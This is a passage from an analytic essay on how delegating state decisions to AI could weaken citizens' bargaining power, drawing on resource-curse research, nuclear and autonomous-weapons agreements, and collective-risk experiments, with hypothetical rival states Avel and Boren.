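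Surveys suggest that people object most to having no say. Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich (2020) asked people in Germany about different ways for the European Union to make decisions. Respondents considered it illegitimate to let AI decide alone, but rated the process and results about equally whether politicians decided alone or together with AI. In a 2021 survey by IE University in Spain, 51% of Europeans supported giving some parliamentary seats to AI. If AI performed well, voters might accept a much larger role for it.

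Reluctant citizens can still comply. In the tax test by Köbis and colleagues, people who instructed an AI agent wanted it to declare 82.9% of their income, while those who instructed a person wanted 85.0% declared. The same gap across a country that taxes a third of income would reduce government revenue by about 0.7% of output. The money would stay in the country, and better audits might recover much of it.

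### What if a state no longer needs its people?

A state gets each of these benefits of consent because people pay taxes, serve in the army, staff its offices and keep the economy running. If AI did most of the work, Avel's government could tax machines, send drones to the border and let software run its ministries. It would have much less reason to offer people anything in return for their cooperation.

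Countries that depend on oil revenue are a partial example. A government that earns most of its money from oil doesn't need to tax its people heavily, so it has less reason to give them a say in spending. It can also pay for popular benefits and a large police force. Michael Ross (2001), in *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?*, compared 113 countries and found that those more dependent on oil exports were less democratic, even after accounting for income and other differences.

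Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011) challenged this in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* They followed individual countries over long periods, in some cases starting in 1800, and found that governments did not generally become less democratic as they earned more from oil and minerals. Jørgen Juel Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that oil income began to help dictators stay in power only in the 1970s, when governments took control of the industry from foreign companies and kept more of the profits.

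That reply is persuasive because the theory is about money that reaches the government. But oil doesn't always destroy democracy. Norway was already a stable democracy when it discovered a large oil field in 1969, and it has remained one. Oil seems to make it easier for existing rulers to stay in power, and in Norway those rulers answered to voters. If AI has a similar effect, it matters a great deal who controls a state when AI starts to produce most of its income.

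Oil states also still depend on workers who can strike and soldiers who can refuse to defend the government. An automated state would not, if its machines always obeyed orders. In Iran, striking oil workers cut production by more than half in late 1978. The following February the army declared itself neutral, and what remained of the shah's government collapsed.

The growth benefits of democracy could also shrink. Acemoglu and colleagues find signs that democracies invest more, educate more children, provide better health care and have less unrest. Schools and clinics raise output mainly by making workers more productive. If the whole 0.7-point benefit came through human work and shrank in proportion to labour's share of output, it would fall to 0.06 points when that share fell from 60% to 5%. Some of the benefit should survive, because a free press and opposition parties can expose a bad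 policy whether people or machines carry it out.

If AI affects power as oil did, power will pass to fewer people rather than to none. Oil money let kings ignore their subjects, but it gave them no reason to give up the throne. Ordinary people's loss of bargaining power would remove an obstacle to handing all decisions to AI, but it would take some further pressure to make rulers give up their own power too.

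### Agreements between rivals

Avel and Boren could also cooperate by agreeing that neither will delegate certain decisions to AI. Competition would then no longer reward either of them for delegating those decisions. In November 2024, President Joe Biden of the United States and President Xi Jinping of China met in Lima and affirmed that people should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons.

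The statement is not a treaty and has no inspections, but it needs little enforcement because each side has good reasons of its own to keep its word. Neither wants a faulty program to start a nuclear war, and a country with missiles hidden in submarines can still retaliate after taking time to decide. An agreement is easiest to keep when delegation would bring a small advantage and a large shared risk.

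Other autonomous weapons are harder to limit because they are so useful. Software that guides drones through jamming can multiply their hits several times over. Governments have discussed such weapons at the United Nations in Geneva since 2014, but the talks work by consensus, so a single state can block a treaty. In November 2025 a committee of the UN General Assembly voted 156 to 5, with the United States and Russia opposed, for a resolution meant to move the talks towards negotiations.

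Checking whether a state has kept such a promise is difficult. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia that expired in February 2026, limited missiles and bombers, which satellites can photograph and inspectors can count. But a drone's software determines whether it needs a person's permission to fire, and an army can change that software minutes after an inspector leaves. Inspectors who could read the code might learn military secrets from it. They would also have to find out whether the officer who gives permission really decides or simply approves everything.

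A promise that nobody can check is easy to break. The Soviet Union signed a ban on biological weapons in 1972 and then secretly employed tens of thousands of people to develop them. Inspectors may have more success with powerful AI, because it needs large data centres that are hard to hide. But counting the computers doesn't reveal which decisions the AI makes.

The time it takes to catch a cheat matters more as the gains from delegation increase. Suppose Avel secretly breaks an agreement and delegates. With a growth advantage of 0.5 percentage points, its economy would gain only 2.5% on Boren's in five years, and Boren could easily respond once it found out. With an advantage of 27 points, Avel's economy would gain 31% on Boren's in the first year, and after five years it would be almost four times as large relative to Boren's as it was at the start. An agreement would therefore be easiest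 to keep before delegation becomes very profitable, but that is when governments have the least reason to think they need one.

### No rival for the whole world

Competition between groups can make each group more cooperative, but the human world as a whole has no other world to compete with. Timothy Waring, Zachary Wood and Eörs Szathmáry (2023) make this argument about the environment in *Characteristic processes of human evolution caused the Anthropocene and may obstruct its global solutions*. Villages, tribes and states became better at cooperating partly because less cooperative ones lost to them. But rivalry between states can make global cooperation harder, because a state that accepts limits for everyone's sake may lose ground to one that doesn't.

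Selection could still act on blocs of countries. Boren and its neighbours could trade freely among themselves and charge higher fees to ships from ports where nobody can overrule the AI. If the bloc prospered, other states would have a reason to accept its rules and join. But the bloc would have to be large enough for the lost trade to matter to Avel, and a rival bloc could offer the same benefits to states that delegate more to AI.

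A worldwide agreement would have to come from foresight. People can cooperate against a shared danger even without a rival group. In 2008 Manfred Milinski and colleagues ran the original version of the collective-risk game with groups of six. Half of the groups reached the target when failure carried a 90% risk of losing everything, but only one in ten did at a 50% risk, and none did at 10%. Governments that thought an AI disaster unlikely might therefore fail to prevent it, even if it would ruin them all.

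The number of players matters too. In the experiment by Terrucha and colleagues, most of the groups of four that played for themselves succeeded at a 50% risk. Only a few states can currently build the most powerful AI, so they could limit what it decides without first persuading two hundred governments. This will become harder if more countries learn to build such systems.
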